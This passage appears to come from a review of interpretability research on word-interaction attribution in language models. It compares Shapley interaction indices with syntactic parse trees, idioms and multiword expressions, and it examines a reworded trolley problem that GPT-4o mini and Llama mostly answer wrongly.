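In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested the effect of masking directly by changing what replaces a missing word. They first trained small networks on artificial languages with known rules. In one language, a string is valid if its round and square brackets nest correctly. Because the networks classified every string correctly, a good method should find a strong interaction between each bracket and its partner.

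Each method's score was the average rank of the true partner. A score of 1 means the true partner always had the strongest interaction, and random scores would give about 0.5. The Shapley interaction index scored 1.000 when each missing bracket was replaced with a bracket of the other type, and 0.989 when replacements were drawn to fit the remaining brackets. It scored only 0.555 when the placeholder was a vector of zeros, so a poor placeholder can hide a rule that the network has learned perfectly.

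They then trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They measured the rank of each word's parent, the word it modifies in the dependency tree. The last two columns show replacements they drew from ordinary text, either one word at a time or together.

| Measure | Zeros | Padding token | Single words | Words drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing both words | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
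| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The effect of removing both words appears to follow grammar when padding tokens replace them, but its agreement with grammar falls to chance when other real words are used instead. This measure includes each word's separate effect, so it does not measure interaction alone. The two Shapley indices' agreement with grammar stays well above 0.5 with all four kinds of replacement, which suggests that it is not an artifact of one particular placeholder.

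Distance could still explain much of it, because English words are often next to their parents, and ranking words by closeness alone would also score above 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema did not control for this. Singhvi and colleagues did, but they used only the padding token. Together, the studies make it likely that interactions partly follow syntax, but neither applies both controls to the same model.

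The agreement between interactions and grammar was also only weakly correlated (0.14) with RoBERTa's judgement that a sentence was acceptable. That measurement used the effect of replacing both words with a padding token, so it provides little evidence about the Shapley indices.

### Idioms and other fixed expressions

The meaning of "break a leg" does not follow from the meanings of "break" and "leg", so a model that has learned the idiom should show a stronger interaction between those words. Singhvi and colleagues tested this by using an automatic tagger to find multiword expressions, including idioms, in Wikipedia text. They compared pairs of tokens from the same expression with the average pair of tokens the same distance apart.

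In BERT, token pairs within an expression interacted more than average at all distances, especially when the predicted token was nearby. In GPT-2, they did so only when the tokens were further apart and further from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that other influences on GPT-2 outweigh the effect of the expression at short distances.

Syntax could account for part of this result. The words of an expression are usually close in the parse tree, while the comparison group includes many pairs that are farther apart, and syntactically close tokens interact more anyway. A better test would compare "break a leg" with a literal phrase that has the same structure, such as "break a plate".

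Predictability also affects the measure. In a related experiment with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, Singhvi and colleagues found that when a word was split into several tokens, those tokens interacted less than adjacent tokens in general. This held in English, German and Turkish, probably because the rest of a word makes a missing piece easy to guess, so hiding that piece removes little information. Interactions were also stronger when the target was harder for the model to predict. Comparing expressions with average pairs therefore requires controlling for prediction difficulty as well as word frequency.

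*Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tests how well models understand idioms. It gives each idiom a compositionality score, which reflects how far a model can infer the meaning from the separate words. Idioms that the models interpreted correctly scored 43% higher in English and 44% higher in Arabic than those they got wrong. This suggests that the models work out some idioms from their parts, so a strong interaction need not mean that a model has memorised the whole phrase. But this is a correlation, and a familiar idiom may also seem easier to infer.

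In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) extend interaction methods to metaphors such as "rising crime". Their task is natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They ask whether it helps to tell the model which two concepts the metaphor connects.

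### Interaction trees and parse trees

If interactions followed grammar closely, then joining the words that interact most should produce something like a parse tree. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, tried this with five kinds of network. They defined the interaction of a phrase as its Shapley value when its words always appear together, minus the sum of the values that its words have when each appears without the others. Starting from single words, their algorithm repeatedly joins the two neighbouring phrases with the highest ratio

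r(a,b) = |B_ab| / (|B_ab| + |B_a′a| + |B_bb′| + |φ_a| + |φ_b|).

B_ab is the interaction between the neighbours a and b, and φ_a and φ_b are their separate contributions. B_a′a is the interaction between a and its other neighbour, a′, and B_bb′ is the interaction between b and its other neighbour, b′.

The researchers compared the resulting trees with parse trees from an automatic parser, using an F1 score that measures how many phrases the two trees share. A score of 100 means the trees match exactly. The networks had learned either to predict whether sentences are acceptable or to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

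| Source of tree | Acceptability | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Convolutional network | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random tree | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Always branching left | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Always branching right | 60.5 | 47.4 |

Most of the networks' trees matched the parse trees about as well as random trees did. BERT's trees matched clearly better on acceptability, which depends more on grammar than sentiment does. But a tree that ignores the words and always branches to the right matched far better than any network's trees, because English phrases tend to branch that way. BERT's score could therefore reflect a tendency to join words near the end of the sentence first, rather than a closer connection to grammar.

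Die Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks' interactions have little to do with syntactic structure. The results support this for the trees, but the trees depend on the joining rule as well as the interactions. Because the ratio includes the separate contributions, two words with strong individual effects may join late even if they interact strongly. Errors in the estimates could also affect the trees, particularly for BERT, whose Shapley values were the least stable and needed the most samples.

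The low scores are consistent with the weak link between interactions and syntax in the other studies, because a modest correlation across thousands of pairs doesn't guarantee the correct tree for any one sentence. The task also matters, since a pair of words can be important for sentiment whether or not it forms a unit of grammar. In sentiment classification, the algorithm usually began by forming phrases with a clearly positive or negative attitude. In one review, the interaction between "inconsistent" and "emotional" turned the contribution of "emotional" from positive to negative, which helped the network reach the correct rating.

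Studies of a model's internal activations often give a clearer picture of syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work on structural probes, which find a subspace of the activations where distances between words match their distances in the parse tree. It criticises the usual practice of judging these probes by a single score over a large collection of text.

But a model may represent grammar without using that representation in the way a probe suggests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 open-weight transformers and found that syntactic features extracted with probes did not predict how well the models did on targeted grammar tests. Interactions come closer to measuring use, because they describe how the output depends on the words. A model may therefore represent a sentence's parse tree internally even when its interaction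 tree doesn't match that parse tree.

### A reworded trolley problem

The studies above look for patterns across many sentences, but Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate one wrong answer. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, and the prompt ends with a warning that pulling the lever may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model must label the statement "You should not pull the lever" true or false. The correct answer is "True", but GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

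SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores, and its scores suggested that the last sentence helped the model answer correctly. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original trolley problem, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it and answered the familiar version instead of the one in the prompt.

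This explanation is plausible, but the interaction alone does not establish it. If the reported value is a Fourier coefficient, its term contributes the same amount when all four words are present as when all four are hidden. A negative value therefore does not show that including the four words together makes the answer worse than leaving them out. Sixteen model calls, one for each way of showing or hiding the four words with the rest of the story intact, would measure their joint effect on the actual prompt.

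SPEX was also limited to interactions among words in the story, because it masked those words and left the question unchanged. The "not" in the question therefore could not appear in any interaction, although the negative wording might itself cause errors. The question also contains "pull the lever", so the model still saw those words when SPEX masked "lever" in the story.

A more direct test of overfitting would replace "trolley" and "lever" with less familiar words that keep the meaning, such as "cart" and "handle". If accuracy rose, that would support the idea that the model is recalling the original puzzle. Asking about "You should pull the lever" instead would show how much of the problem comes from the negation.

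Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly, with an accuracy of 11.8% over 1,000 runs, but its interactions were different. Many words in the last sentence had negative individual effects, and "you haven't yet" formed a strong third-order interaction. The first word of the story, "A", had a strong negative interaction with "trolley". The two models in this example seem to make the same mistake for different reasons, although Lou and colleagues found that language models share many of their strongest interactions.

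Kang and colleagues then removed the last sentence, and Llama's accuracy rose to 20.8%. If that figure also comes from 1,000 runs, the increase is too large to be due to chance. The increase confirms that the sentence as a whole made Llama more likely to answer this prompt incorrectly, even though the risk of strain is another reason not to pull the lever. The rest of the story was intact, so the effect is not limited to text with half its words masked.

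The test does not confirm the interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet", because removing the sentence removes 15 words at once, and any of them could be responsible, separately or together. SHAP also gave negative scores to "pulling" and "lever", which are also in that sentence, so the result does not clearly favour SPEX over word scores. Llama still answered incorrectly 79% of the time without the sentence, so the sentence does not explain most of the errors.

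Unlike the HotpotQA test, this example has no human labels for the relevant words, and a 47-word story contains 16,215 possible groups of three. To test the reported group, an experimenter could run the full prompt in all eight versions that keep or replace "you", "haven't" and "yet", first using the unknown-word symbol as the replacement and then using neutral words.
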